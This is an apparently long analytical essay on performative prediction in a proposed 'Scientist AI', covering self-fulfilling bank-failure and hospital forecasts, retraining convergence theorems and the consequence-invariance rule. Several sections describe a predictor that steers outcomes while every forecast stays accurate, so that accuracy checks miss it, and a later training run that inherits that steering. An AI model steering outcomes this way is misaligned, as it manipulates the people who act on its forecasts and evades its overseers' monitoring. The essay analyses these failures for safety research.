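Suppose α is 0.5 and someone's features alone would give them an income of 40 (in thousands of dollars). The old predictor returns 40, so the outcome is 40 + 0.5 × 40, or 60. The new predictor returns 20 for the same person, and the true outcome becomes 50. The trained model multiplies 20 by 1.5 and returns 30, which is 20 too low. A model trained without the predictions would have returned 60, which is 10 too high. Including the logged answer increased the error because the model could not learn from the data how to use it properly. The trained model's error doesn't shrink as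 α does. It would still be 20 too low for this person if predictions had no effect at all.

Other ways of dividing the credit fit the records equally well, so this preference must come from how the fitting software breaks ties. Least-squares software commonly favours small coefficients, and if that happened here, changing the units could change which explanation it picks.

But when the researchers added noise to the old predictor, made it more complex or rounded its output to four values, the model with access to the predictions did as well as a model trained directly on data from the new predictor. Even a small amount of noise was enough. In a version with small neural networks, where the true relationship had three hidden units, the logged predictions started to help once the old predictor had more than three.

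With 5,000 training records, however, the errors grew as the new predictor's answers moved away from the old one's, so the paper recommends changing a deployed model gradually. Another test used a model with the wrong mathematical form on three datasets, covering income, travel time and credit. Access to the predictions improved accuracy at almost every strength of effect, but reduced it slightly when the effect was very weak.

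Nobody in these experiments reacted to a forecast, so they are evidence about learning from records, not about how people behave. The main analysis also assumes that a prediction about one person affects only that person. Bank runs violate this assumption because a forecast about one bank can frighten another bank's depositors. An appendix covers the case where each outcome depends on the person's own prediction with weight α and on the neighbours' average prediction with weight β. If neighbours receive similar predictions, ordinary records reveal the combined effect, α + β, while an experiment that changes one person's prediction at a time reveals only α. A test that changed one bank's forecast at a time would therefore probably underestimate the effect of changing them all.

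### Why newer versions of the system don't solve the problem

Engineers will replace the Predictor from time to time, and the new one will answer some questions differently. This adds some variation to the dataset without extra effort, but there is a good argument that it won't help much. I am not aware of a direct test, so what follows is reasoning.

 

Suppose the system publishes 80% one year and 90% of the small lenders fail. The next version publishes 40%, and 30% fail. The milder forecast may have calmed depositors. But the lenders may also have raised new capital during the year, which would explain both the lower failure rate and, once it appeared in the training records, the retrained Predictor's lower estimate. Time is therefore a confounder, meaning something that influences both the answer and the outcome, and it is probably present in nearly every comparison between versions.

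Comparing bank types whose forecasts changed with types whose forecasts stayed the same would remove the effects of shocks that hit all banks equally, such as a recession. It would not remove the effects of whatever led the Predictor to revise its forecasts for one type and not the other. The cleanest variation between versions would come from changes unrelated to the banks, such as a corrected software error or small differences between two training runs on the same dataset.

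### An exact posterior keeps both explanations

When several explanations fit the data equally well, a Bayesian posterior in theory keeps them all. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues present this as a safety advantage because the system considers every plausible explanation "without prematurely committing to any single explanation". The amount of protection this gives depends on the prior.

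One explanation is that 90% of small lenders fail whatever anyone announces. A rival explanation is that their failure rate follows the response curve from the bank example. The table shows the Guardrail's prediction of how much announcing a 90% chance of failure would raise the odds of failure.

| Weight on the two explanations | Failures expected with no forecast | Failures expected after announcing 90% | Increase in the odds |
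|---|---|---|---|
| All on the response curve (the truth) | 20% | 90% | 36 times |
| Equal | 55% | 90% | 7.4 times |
| 1,024 to 1 for "they fail anyway" | 89.9% | 90% | 1.01 times |
| All on "they fail anyway" | 90% | 90% | none |

The odds are 1,024 to 1 against the theory with a forecast effect if it takes ten more bits to describe, which is plausible because it includes an extra mechanism. The posterior still contains both explanations, but it would give the Guardrail almost no basis for withholding the forecast.

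Even equal weights cause trouble for the Scaffold's consistency test, which looks for an answer q that the Predictor would still give after q is public. With equal weights, the Predictor's estimate after announcing q is 45% plus half of f(q), and only q = 90% satisfies the test. An announcement of 10% would be correct if the response curve is right, but the Predictor would expect a 50% chance of failure after it, so 10% fails the test. An honest Predictor that is evenly split on whether the lenders were doomed therefore leaves the Scaffold with only the answer that ruins the banks. The outcome then depends on whether the Guardrail's threshold is low enough to react to a 7.4-fold increase in the odds.

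Evidence from other topics could change the weights given to the competing explanations. A general theory that people act on the system's forecasts needs its extra bits only once, and then applies to banks, hospitals and elections. Without it, each case in which the outcome matched a poorly founded forecast needs a separate explanation. If the general theory takes thirty extra bits to describe and each separate explanation takes ten, the two descriptions are equally long after three such cases, and each further case multiplies the odds for the general theory by 1,024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues have a similar condition on complexity, and remark that the "natural inaccuracies" of predictions can help to identify their effect. A very accurate earlier model would therefore leave the fewest clues that its forecasts had influenced outcomes.

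Bengio and colleagues require the data to be informative. As the dataset grows, it must come to reveal as much about the true causal model as all observable facts together would. But if the system never gives small lenders a different forecast, the result of doing so is not an observable fact, and the dataset could meet the requirement without showing which causal model is true. They accept that some causal models will remain impossible to tell apart, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which the reverse is true. That ambiguity is harmless, but whether seventy banks survive depends on how the system resolves the ambiguity about them.

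### A network may settle on one

The Predictor only approximates the posterior, and an approximation might not preserve a tie. A network trained only to fit the records would have the same training loss whether it returned 20%, 55% or 90% when asked about small lenders without a forecast. Its architecture, starting point and optimiser would determine which figure it returned. This is an argument, not an established result, though the Census experiment is a small example. The regression attributed the whole effect to the prediction, although a different division would have fit the data equally well. A linear regression is weak evidence about a large network, and the regression's mistake was the opposite of concluding that "they fail anyway".

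In principle, the Scientist AI design addresses this problem. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only when the network matches the posterior on every query, including queries about forecasts that nobody published. A network that returned 90% where the posterior is 55% would then have a higher loss. To train the network this way, they suggested in their 2025 plan that it also learn from synthetic examples, which a world model generates from sampled theories. The network should learn 55% if the world model samples both explanations in the right proportions, but if the world model samples only one, the synthetic examples will pass that error on to the network.

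The 2025 paper acknowledges that the learned network will not be a global optimum. The 2026 paper assumes only that errors become rare across the queries the system receives in use, so the system could still answer unusual queries badly. It therefore matters how often, and how carefully, training covers what happens without a forecast.

### Questions about a world without the answer

That question gets harder the longer the system is in use. At first, almost every record predates the system, so the network has plenty of examples of banks without forecasts. After ten years, nearly all the recent records follow a forecast, and the remaining examples come from a period with different regulations, banks and depositor habits. To estimate what lenders would do without a forecast under today's conditions, the network has to combine features that no longer occur together in any record. Its answer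 may be right, but nobody can check it against an outcome.

Some recent cases will have no forecast, but they will be poor comparisons for the cases that do. Regulators may not ask about banks that worry nobody, and those banks would rarely fail anyway. The Guardrail withholds answers when it predicts that publishing them would cause harm, so the banks affected will tend to be fragile. A fair comparison would require withholding answers at random.

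*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a further difficulty with asking a predictive model about a world in which people ignore its output. People are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so the model has to infer why they did, and the reason may be strange. In the paper's most extreme case, the model infers that a deceptive AI has already taken control. A milder version could affect the banks. If the system has published a forecast every year for ten years, a year with no forecast suggests that something went wrong, perhaps that officials suppressed a bad figure. The network would then predict a high failure rate for a reason unrelated to how depositors react when no forecast is published. Setting the released answer by intervention is meant to block that inference.

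### What historical data reward

Hubinger and colleagues also ask how a model treats its own influence when all its training data predate it. None of its predictions affected those data, so training never rewarded it for allowing for its influence. Training never rewarded it for ignoring its influence either, because the data contain no case in which its prediction should have had an effect and did not. Its behaviour after release therefore depends on how it generalises. It has some examples to generalise from, because the data include forecasts by earlier models and people's reasoning about how others will react to their forecasts.

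*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) takes the firmer view that if the training labels are independent of the system's answers, the deployed system will keep acting as if its answers had no effect, whether or not they do. That seems right for a narrow classifier, which cannot represent its own deployment. It is less convincing for a network trained on much of what people have written, including accounts of how such systems are used. A Scientist AI would be such a network, so it seems safer to plan for the view of Hubinger and colleagues.

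Hubinger and colleagues note that data influenced by a close predecessor come near to self-reference, and a Predictor from an earlier run is about as close a predecessor as there could be. If the retraining data include the predecessor's answers and those answers varied, a network that accounts for their effect will fit the data better, so training now rewards doing so. If the answers never varied, training favors neither accounting for their effect nor ignoring it, much as before deployment. Even if nobody logged the answers, a new Predictor might be able to work out what they were, since it has learned from most of the same data.

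### An effect that users can query, or one mixed into the answer

Suppose nine in ten small lenders receive an 80% forecast of failure and fail 90% of the time, while the rest receive no forecast and fail 20% of the time. If someone asks the new Predictor how likely a small lender is to fail, without mentioning a forecast, the correct answer is the average, 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%, or 83%. Even a perfect posterior would give this figure, although it is too low for lenders with a forecast and far too high for those without one. The question is about the world as it is, which includes the system's forecasts, so some mixing of the two cases is unavoidable.

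Two Predictors could both return 83% here but have learned different things. One returns 90% when the query specifies a released answer of 80%, 10% when it specifies a released answer of 10%, and 20% when it specifies that no answer is released. The other returns 83% in all three cases. They would score the same on any test made up of plain questions.

Only the former is useful to the Scaffold, which could learn from it that announcing 10% would be accurate and that silence is far safer than announcing 80%. With the latter, the consistency test accepts only 83%, and the Guardrail finds no difference between publishing and withholding. The system announces 83%, and 90% of the lenders fail.

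An auditor could ask the same question with several different released answers and see whether the Predictor's estimate changes. If it does, the Predictor has learned that the released answer affects the outcome, though it may have learned the wrong effect. If it doesn't, the released answer may make no difference, or the Predictor may never have had the data to learn that it does.

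## What repeated retraining converges to

Over many rounds of retraining, the Predictor's errors may shrink, grow or swing back and forth, depending mainly on how strongly people react to its answers.

In the simplest case, nobody corrects for those reactions. Suppose the regulator asks about small lenders once a year, the Scaffold releases the Predictor's figure unchanged, and engineers retrain on the latest year's closures without recording the forecast. Each new answer is then the previous year's failure rate, so if the system publishes q this year, it will publish f(q) next year.

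### The banks, year by year

Suppose the first dataset covers twenty small lenders in bad years. If nine of them failed, the first forecast is 45%, and if eleven failed, it is 55%. The response curve then gives two different histories:

| Year | Forecast, starting from 45% | Banks that fail | Forecast, starting from 55% | Banks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
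| 3 | 30% | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

Neither history changes from the fourth year on. By then, a difference of two banks in the first dataset has led to a difference of eighty failures a year per hundred lenders.

Between 30% and 70% the curve has a slope of 2, so each retraining doubles the forecast's distance from 50%. A first forecast of 50.1% would reach 90% after nine retrainings. A forecast of exactly 50% would be correct on average, but chance would move later forecasts away from it. If a hundred lenders each fail independently with probability 50%, the number of failures typically differs from fifty by about five, so the next forecast would be about 45% or 55%.

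Monitoring the forecast's accuracy would be misleading. In the history that starts from 55%, the forecast is too low by 5 points, then 10, then 20, and then exactly right. Engineers could easily conclude that the crisis had been worsening faster than the model could track until retraining caught up. But each correction, though accurate about the year that had just ended, made the next year worse. From the fourth year on, the system is well calibrated in both histories.

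The Predictor can be honest throughout, because each version reports what its dataset supports. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to Predictors with goals that nobody specified. They leave out harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, and the history that starts from 55% seems to be an example of such harm.

A temporary shock can also move the forecast from one stable value to the other. Suppose the forecast has settled at 10% and a recession closes 55% of the lenders in a single year. The next forecast is 55%, and three retrainings later it is 90%, although the recession has ended. If a government guarantee then held failures to 40% for one year, the forecast would fall to 40%, then 30%, then 10%.

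### A general model of retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues described the general version of this process in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, which shares its title with the later survey. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ, and they call D the distribution map. For the banks, θ is the forecast q, and D(q) is a population of banks of which a share f(q) fail. They assume the map stays the same over time, so that deploying the same model in two different years gives the same distribution. A recession would break that assumption, and so would depositors learning to distrust the forecasts.

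The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures the model's error on a single case Z. In this formula, changing θ also changes the data, whereas ordinary training holds the data fixed and varies only the model.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Performative stability therefore generalises the idea of a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues use the name repeated risk minimisation for retraining in which the next model, θₜ₊₁, is the one with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ).

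"Performative Prediction" uses a biased coin to show that stable and optimal models can differ. With figures chosen for illustration, suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining from a forecast of 70% gives 74%, then 74.8%, and converges to 75%, where the forecast is correct. A forecast of about 83% is too high, since the chance of heads is then only about 77%, but it has a lower performative risk, with an average squared error of 0.183 against 0.188. The error is lower because the higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

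A developer who minimised performative risk directly would therefore favour an exaggerated forecast because it makes the world more predictable. Consequence-invariance forbids such training. Whether ordinary retraining is a milder form of it is a separate question.

According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal. They also give conditions under which performative risk is convex, which makes it much easier to minimise directly.

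Minimising performative risk would not protect the banks, however, because the loss measures forecast errors, not how many banks close. If the loss is the squared error for each bank, the performative risk is 0.09 at forecasts of both 10% and 90%, so both are optimal as well as stable. The forecast of 50% is also performatively stable, even though its performative risk of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. This means only that retraining would leave a forecast of exactly 50% unchanged, not that it would return the forecast to 50% after a small disturbance.

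### When retraining must converge

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people's reactions are mild enough compared with the shape of the loss. Their condition uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
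- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as either the model or the data change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and repeated risk minimisation converges to it from any starting point.

The proof compares two models, θ and θ′, and the models G(θ) and G(θ′) that result from retraining on the data each one produces. The two sets of data are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. On the data from θ′, the gradient at G(θ′) is zero, because that is where the loss is lowest. (This ignores limits on the allowed parameters, which the full proof handles.) On the data from θ, the gradient at the same point can be at most βε‖θ − θ′‖, since β limits how much the gradient changes when the data move. Strong convexity means that a point with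 a small gradient must be close to the minimum, at a distance of at most the gradient divided by γ. It follows that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining any two models brings them closer together by at least a fixed factor. This makes retraining a contraction, so by the Banach fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single fixed point, whatever the starting model.

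Suppose depositors were calmer, so that the failure rate was 10% plus half the forecast. If the first forecast was 80%, repeated retraining would produce forecasts of 50%, 35%, 27.5% and 23.75%, approaching the only fixed point, 20%. Each retraining halves the distance to 20%, so a bad first dataset does only temporary damage.

For a single forecast and squared error, β and γ are both 2, so γ/β is 1. The sensitivity ε is the steepest slope of the response curve. The theorem's condition then requires that a one-point change in the forecast always changes the failure rate by less than one point. The original bank example has a slope of 2 in the middle, so it doesn't meet the condition. The theorem's conclusion that there is only one stable forecast is also false there, since the curve has three.

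Perdomo and colleagues show that the limit on ε can't be raised, because once ε reaches γ/β there are cases in which retraining never converges. Retraining can still converge in a particular case that breaks the condition, as it does for the banks, which settle at 10% or 90%, on the flat parts of the curve. Convergence to a fixed point depends on the slope at that point, whereas the theorem uses the steepest slope anywhere.

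The paper also proves that all stable and optimal models lie within a distance of 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is a limit on how fast the loss changes with the data. A stable model is therefore nearly optimal if ε is small. For the banks, L is 2 and the bound is 4, but two forecasts can differ by at most 1, so the bound gives no information.

### A simulation with loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem in a credit-scoring simulation. They started from real records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted on a loan. The lender used a logistic regression with ten features, and applicants could change three of them: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. After each new model, every applicant shifted those features to lower their predicted risk, by an amount proportional to ε. The lender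 then retrained on the shifted records.

Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and failed to converge for large ones. In a version with only two features, a large ε made the model swing back and forth. Only one setting, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition. Updating the model by a single gradient step each round, instead of retraining it fully, also converged when ε was small, even though no setting met the condition for that method. The conditions therefore seem stricter than necessary, and retraining can work well when they are not met.

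The simulated applicants changed how they looked to the lender, but their chance of default stayed the same. The experiment is therefore evidence about people gaming a score, and it does not show how retraining behaves when forecasts cause the outcomes they predict.

The theorem is also of limited use for large neural networks, because their losses are not strongly convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits networks better because two networks with very different weights can give the same answers. Strong convexity is still a common assumption, though. For example, *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) states its background convergence result under the same three conditions as the 2020 paper.

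For a Scientist AI, the response curve for each question may be a better guide to where retraining converges than a theorem about parameters. A network flexible enough to match the failure rate of each type of bank separately would move each forecast along its own curve. A network that generalises from one type to another could spread an error between them. For example, closures among small lenders might raise its forecast for savings banks, and the higher forecast could then cause a run on savings banks.

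### Retraining on old and new records together

So far, each Predictor has learned only from the latest year. A Scientist AI's dataset would grow with each training run, so each version would learn from old and new years together. This slows the process but does not reverse it.

Suppose ten years of old records show an average failure rate of 55%, and the Predictor returns the plain average of all the years it has seen. In the first year 60% of the lenders fail, which raises the average to about 55.5%. As long as the forecast is between 30% and 70%, each new year's failure rate is twice as far from 50% as the current average, so the average keeps moving away from 50%. It takes 33 years to reach 70%, compared with two when the engineers use only the latest year. A good Predictor would give recent years more weight if it had learned that failure rates change over time, and its forecast would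 then reach 70% sooner.

Pooling also protects against shocks. If the Predictor averages the last ten years and nine had a 10% failure rate, one recession year at 55% raises the forecast only to 14.5%, and the failure rate among lenders returns to 10%. But pooling makes a bad equilibrium harder to leave. After ten years at 90%, a rescue that held failures to 10% would have to last six years before the average fell below 50%.

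Convergence also stops the system from producing evidence that could expose the problem. On the way from 55% to 90%, the system publishes four different forecasts, and a log of them would give a later Predictor some information about the response curve. Once the forecast is 90% every year, new log entries add no variation.

A hospital simulation provides some evidence on both pooling and self-fulfilling errors. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used 31,269 records of intensive care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that if a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, a clinician who trusts it may switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient then dies. In the simulation, they recorded a death for every wrong prediction of death and updated the model on the altered records. They did not change the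 outcome when the model wrongly predicted survival, reasoning that a patient who would die despite treatment would still die.

The main measure was the false positive rate, the share of surviving patients whom the model flags as likely to die. It started at 20% and, when clinicians trusted the model completely, kept rising with each update. The AUC stayed about the same because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the updates left the ranking mostly intact. But they moved the cut-off, so the model flagged more and more patients who would have lived.

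False positives rose at very different rates depending on how the researchers updated the model. They rose fastest when each update was a single training step on the newest batch alone, and slowest when updates also included the original training data, from before the model was in use. Retraining on only the past year was among the worst methods when there was feedback, although earlier work had recommended it for keeping up with changes in hospital record systems.

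Adam and colleagues also compared yearly retraining with no retraining, using random forests (models that combine many decision trees) and two decades of records. Without feedback, the model retrained every year did much better than the one trained only on the first two years, but with feedback it did worse.

The simulation assumes a harsh version of the mechanism it studies. If clinicians trust the model completely, every false prediction of death causes the patient to die. Errors can only turn survivors into deaths, so nothing pushes the false positive rate back down. The effect was much smaller when the simulated clinicians were more sceptical. The results are better evidence of how the updating methods compare than of how fast a real hospital model would get worse.

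### Warnings that erase their own evidence

A useful warning can look wrong because people acted on it, as the sepsis warning did. In the bank-rescue example, 20% of banks fail after a forecast of 50% or more, and 80% fail otherwise. A system retrained on only the latest year would therefore alternate between forecasts of 80% and 20% indefinitely. Perdomo and colleagues use essentially the same example, with outcomes of 0 and 1, to show that a performatively stable model may not exist.

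Pooling does help here. The average of all past years would settle near 50%, because a forecast above 50% adds a low figure to the average and a forecast below it adds a high one. The forecast would still miss by about 30 points each year, which is the smallest error possible in this case.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) uses influenza as a simple example. Risk assessments lead to widespread vaccination, so fewer people fall ill, and a new assessment based on those years could suggest that vaccination is unnecessary. The paper describes a similar problem with drugs. Suppose a model finds that a drug raises the risk of emergency hospital admission, and doctors take patients off it. If engineers then train a new model on which drugs patients were taking at the start of the year and who was admitted by the end, the new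 model will underestimate the drug's danger, because many of the patients listed as taking it had stopped.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of people would catch influenza without a warning, and that each percentage point in the forecast persuades enough people to get vaccinated to lower the rate by half a point. The first forecast is 30%, and 15% fall ill. Retraining on each outcome then produces forecasts of 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, approaching 20%, where the forecast is accurate. If officials had kept announcing 30%, the rate would have stayed at 15%, and the forecast would have looked twice as high as it should be. Retraining removes that error but raises the illness rate from 15% to 20%.

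Liley and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that a higher score leads to a stronger intervention, that the intervention lowers the risk, and that each new model exactly fits the latest data. The response curve then slopes downward everywhere and has exactly one fixed point, a score that matches the risk that remains after people act on it. If the curve is shallow enough, successive scores alternate above and below the fixed point, getting closer each time. If the slope at the fixed point is −1 or steeper, the scores end up switching between two values, unless the first score is already the fixed point. Even when the scores converge, they generally don't prevent the most harm possible for a given amount of intervention.

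They also constructed a case in which a better model appears to be worse. The data were synthetic, with two features and 100 training examples. The first model gave every patient one of two scores, 73% or 20%, and its average error was 12.4 points. The second was a logistic regression of the same form as the true risk, and its average error without interventions was 5.6 points. But when simulated doctors acted on the first model's scores, the second model's error was 19.7 points. The interventions lowered the risk of patients on one side of the first model's dividing line and raised it on the other, which left a pattern that a logistic regression fits badly. A hospital that compared the two errors might reject the better method and keep the first model.

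Liley and colleagues suggest a way to update the model that avoids part of this problem. The hospital keeps using the old score, lets doctors act on it, and then applies the new score as well. The new model was trained on patients whose doctors had already seen the old score, so it stays valid only while doctors keep seeing that score first. In a simplified setting, they prove that repeating this process brings everyone toward the same level of risk if the interventions respond gradually enough. In some other cases the scores become chaotic. This part of the paper was not peer reviewed, and adding another round of interventions for each new model may not be practical.

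Some health services already face the updating problem. When developers built version 4 of SPARRA, a Scottish tool that predicts emergency hospital admissions, general practitioners could already see the scores from version 3 and might have acted on them. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* lists performative effects among the practical issues in deploying the new version. However, SPARRA's history doesn't provide a clean measurement of how retraining changes the scores.

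The only numerical evidence again comes from simulations. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a 2022 preprint by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, used real records from 130,000 patients to simulate hospitals acting on a model's predictions. For deaths in intensive care, they divided the records into ten equal periods, trained a model on one, deployed it in the next and retrained it at the end of each. Whenever the model correctly predicted a death, the simulated staff had a fixed chance of preventing it. If they did, the record showed a survivor with the features of a dying patient.

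Even when staff prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. With each model's cut-off set to catch 90% of deaths, false alarms rose from 56 to 73 of every 100 survivors. Performance dropped in the first one or two retrainings and then roughly levelled off. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the influenza example would suggest.

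Averaged over all the retrainings, the model correctly cleared 60% of survivors when its predictions had no effect, 48% when staff prevented 5% of predicted deaths and 41% when they prevented half. Preventing ten times as many deaths lowered the share by only another 7 points, so something else may explain much of the initial 12-point drop. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared would die because staff neglected them. If the model still has to catch 90% of deaths, a few such deaths among patients who look healthy could require a much lower cut-off.

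The study appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023), the study's mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors correctly cleared, after retraining. In the preprint, Vaid and colleagues also tried adding a marker for patients whose care the model had changed, and dropping those patients from the data, but neither fully restored the model's performance.

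### One forecast can distort the data for another

Vaid and colleagues also simulated a case where the two models predicted different things. The first model predicted acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, and the later one predicted death within five days of entering intensive care. The later model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. Some of those deaths would not have happened if hospitals had already been using the first model. The simulation removed 18 deaths from the training data when staff prevented 5% of the predicted kidney injuries, and 185 when they prevented half.

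The second model's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst. The share of survivors correctly cleared fell from 63% to 58% at the lower rate and 54% at the higher one. Marking or dropping the affected patients helped to varying degrees at low rates of prevention and made no noticeable difference at high ones.

Liley's model and the bank calculation each cover a single question whose answer affects its own outcome. A Scientist AI would answer questions about nearly everything, and many of the outcomes are connected. If its forecast causes seventy extra lenders to close, local firms lose credit and some lay off workers, so the next dataset contains higher unemployment in those towns. Engineers who had logged every unemployment forecast could still miss the cause, because the forecast that raised unemployment was about banks.

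## Whether retraining rewards answers that steer outcomes

In the examples so far, nobody picked a model because of how its answers affected the world. The forecast for small lenders, for example, climbed from 55% to 90% because each version learned from the previous year's closures. Retraining would be more dangerous if it also favoured versions whose answers make the world easier to predict, because a network selected this way could learn to influence people systematically.

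### Drift needs no preference

Vanessa Kosoy gave a model of drift in a comment on John_Maxwell's forum post *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). Each round, a system predicts either A or B. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The system doesn't know that its predictions affect the outcomes, so it estimates how often B happens from past outcomes and predicts B that often. If it starts by predicting B in half the rounds, B happens in 50.5% of them, and the estimate rises. Kosoy sketches a proof that the system ends up predicting B every time.

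Nothing in this model rewards the system for choosing B. The system comes to favor B only because predictions of A sometimes fail and predictions of B never do. If predictions of B also failed 1% of the time, the system would settle at half and half, even though outcomes would be easier to predict if one of them nearly always happened.

*Predictors as Agents*, another forum post, originally argued that if a model's predictions influence its own data, a very accurate model must contain some way of finding fixed points (self-fulfilling predictions), and ordinary training would then push it toward the ones with the lowest error. A later update to the post withdraws this argument. Suppose a model makes one self-fulfilling prediction 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. The records then contain the two outcomes in the same proportions, and training pushes the model to match them. If the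 second outcome is easier to predict in detail, the model gets better at the details but still predicts that outcome only 30% of the time.

Drift and selection can lead to different forecasts, as a change to the bank example shows. Suppose 25% of the banks fail when depositors are calm, instead of 10%, and the rest of the response curve stays the same. Forecasts of 25% and 90% are then both fixed points. If the system starts at 25%, retraining keeps it there. But the average squared error per bank is about 0.19 at 25% and 0.09 at 90%, because a year in which nearly every bank fails is easier to predict than one in which a quarter do. A developer who chose the version with the lower error would switch to 90%, and 65 more banks in every hundred would fail.

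### What consequence-invariance forbids

Bengio and his co-authors state their ban on this kind of selection in two ways. The informal version covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects or wants to happen, when its answers are released. Choosing between checkpoints by their error after deployment would break the ban.

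The rule still allows Bengio and colleagues to train the Predictor to forecast the consequences of its own answers, and later runs to learn from those consequences. Ninety bank closures can count as evidence and raise the weight of theories that predicted many closures, but they must not count in favour of the version of the Predictor whose forecast preceded them.

The formal version uses shuffles of the future, which pair up possible worlds that have the same past and the same prior probability, and swap them. If someone will toss a fair coin next June, one shuffle swaps heads and tails in every possible world, along with whatever follows from the toss. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if no shuffle changes its answers, so that, for example, it gives heads and tails the same probability. A training objective is consequence-invariant if a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart always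 get the same score.

Suppose two Predictors are equally accurate, but one makes heads more likely when people act on its answers. An objective that favours heads would give that one a better score. After the swap, the same Predictor makes tails more likely, so the objective would have to score it worse than the other. A consequence-invariant objective gives each Predictor the same score before and after the swap, so it can't favour heads.

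Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant because it depends only on the prior, which the shuffles preserve, and the dataset, which they leave unchanged. A Predictor that answered 50% to everything would also pass, so passing the test shows neutrality but is little evidence of accuracy. Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process and not to the trained network, because a real network makes lopsided errors and would almost certainly fail. They call the requirement strong and hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the informal ban for future work.

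### A walk that follows its forecasts

The main example is a counter that starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. The system forecasts the chance of a step to the right from each position, and the real chance equals the forecast it releases, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any forecast between those limits is therefore correct once released.

A Predictor could exploit this by forecasting a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the counter is below +10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above. The counter would move to +10 and stay near it. Every forecast would be correct, so checking accuracy would not reveal a problem.

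Consequence-invariance rules out the Predictor that steers toward +10. Under a shuffle that swaps left and right, the forecast of a right step at any position must equal the forecast of a left step at the mirror position. A Predictor that gives 75% for a right step at +5 must therefore give 75% for a left step at −5, which leaves 25% for a right step there. The steering Predictor gives 75% for a right step at both positions, so it fails the test.

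Bengio and colleagues point out the two main gaps in this protection. A Predictor that always pushes the counter back toward zero passes, because zero is its own mirror image. By the same reasoning, so does one that pulls the counter toward +10 from the right half of the line and toward −10 from the left half. More generally, the amount of protection depends on how many shuffles swap the event in question with something else, and on whether the query language can express the swapped events. Bengio and colleagues call this "a critical caveat that we do not analyze in this paper". The example also assumes a prior under which all released forecasts are equally likely.

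The bank example probably has no useful mirror image, because failure and survival have different causes and effects. In the original example, 20% of the banks fail if the system publishes nothing, whereas 80% would fail in a mirror-image world. Bengio and colleagues do count a swap between fixed points as a shuffle if the fixed points have equal prior probability. If the 10% and 90% fixed points met that condition, the formal rule would forbid training from favouring either one for its consequences. Otherwise, the rule doesn't apply to the choice between them.

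### A second run inherits the first one's steering

Every shuffle leaves the past unchanged, so the definition of the past matters. Bengio and colleagues include in it every variable that could have caused a record in the dataset. They place the current system's released answers in the future, but an earlier version's answers may well have caused some of the records, so on the most natural reading of the definitions, those earlier answers belong to the past. Consequence-invariance therefore compares possible futures after the next release and does not address how the existing records came about.

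Suppose an error in training makes the first Predictor steer their counter toward +10, and engineers record the counter's position for a few thousand turns without recording the forecasts. In that record, the counter steps right 75% of the time when it is below +10 and 25% of the time when it is above. A second Predictor, trained on the record without information that forecasts move the counter, would model the drift toward +10 as having some cause in the world. It would forecast that drift, and its forecasts would come true.

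In this example, an exact posterior would pass the consequence-invariance test, as every exact posterior does. The counter stays near +10 even though no one rewarded the second version for steering. Logging the forecasts would not settle the matter either, because the first version always gave the same forecast at the same position, so the log has no different forecasts to compare there. Similarly, the climb from 55% to 90% among the small lenders could happen even if every run obeys the ban.

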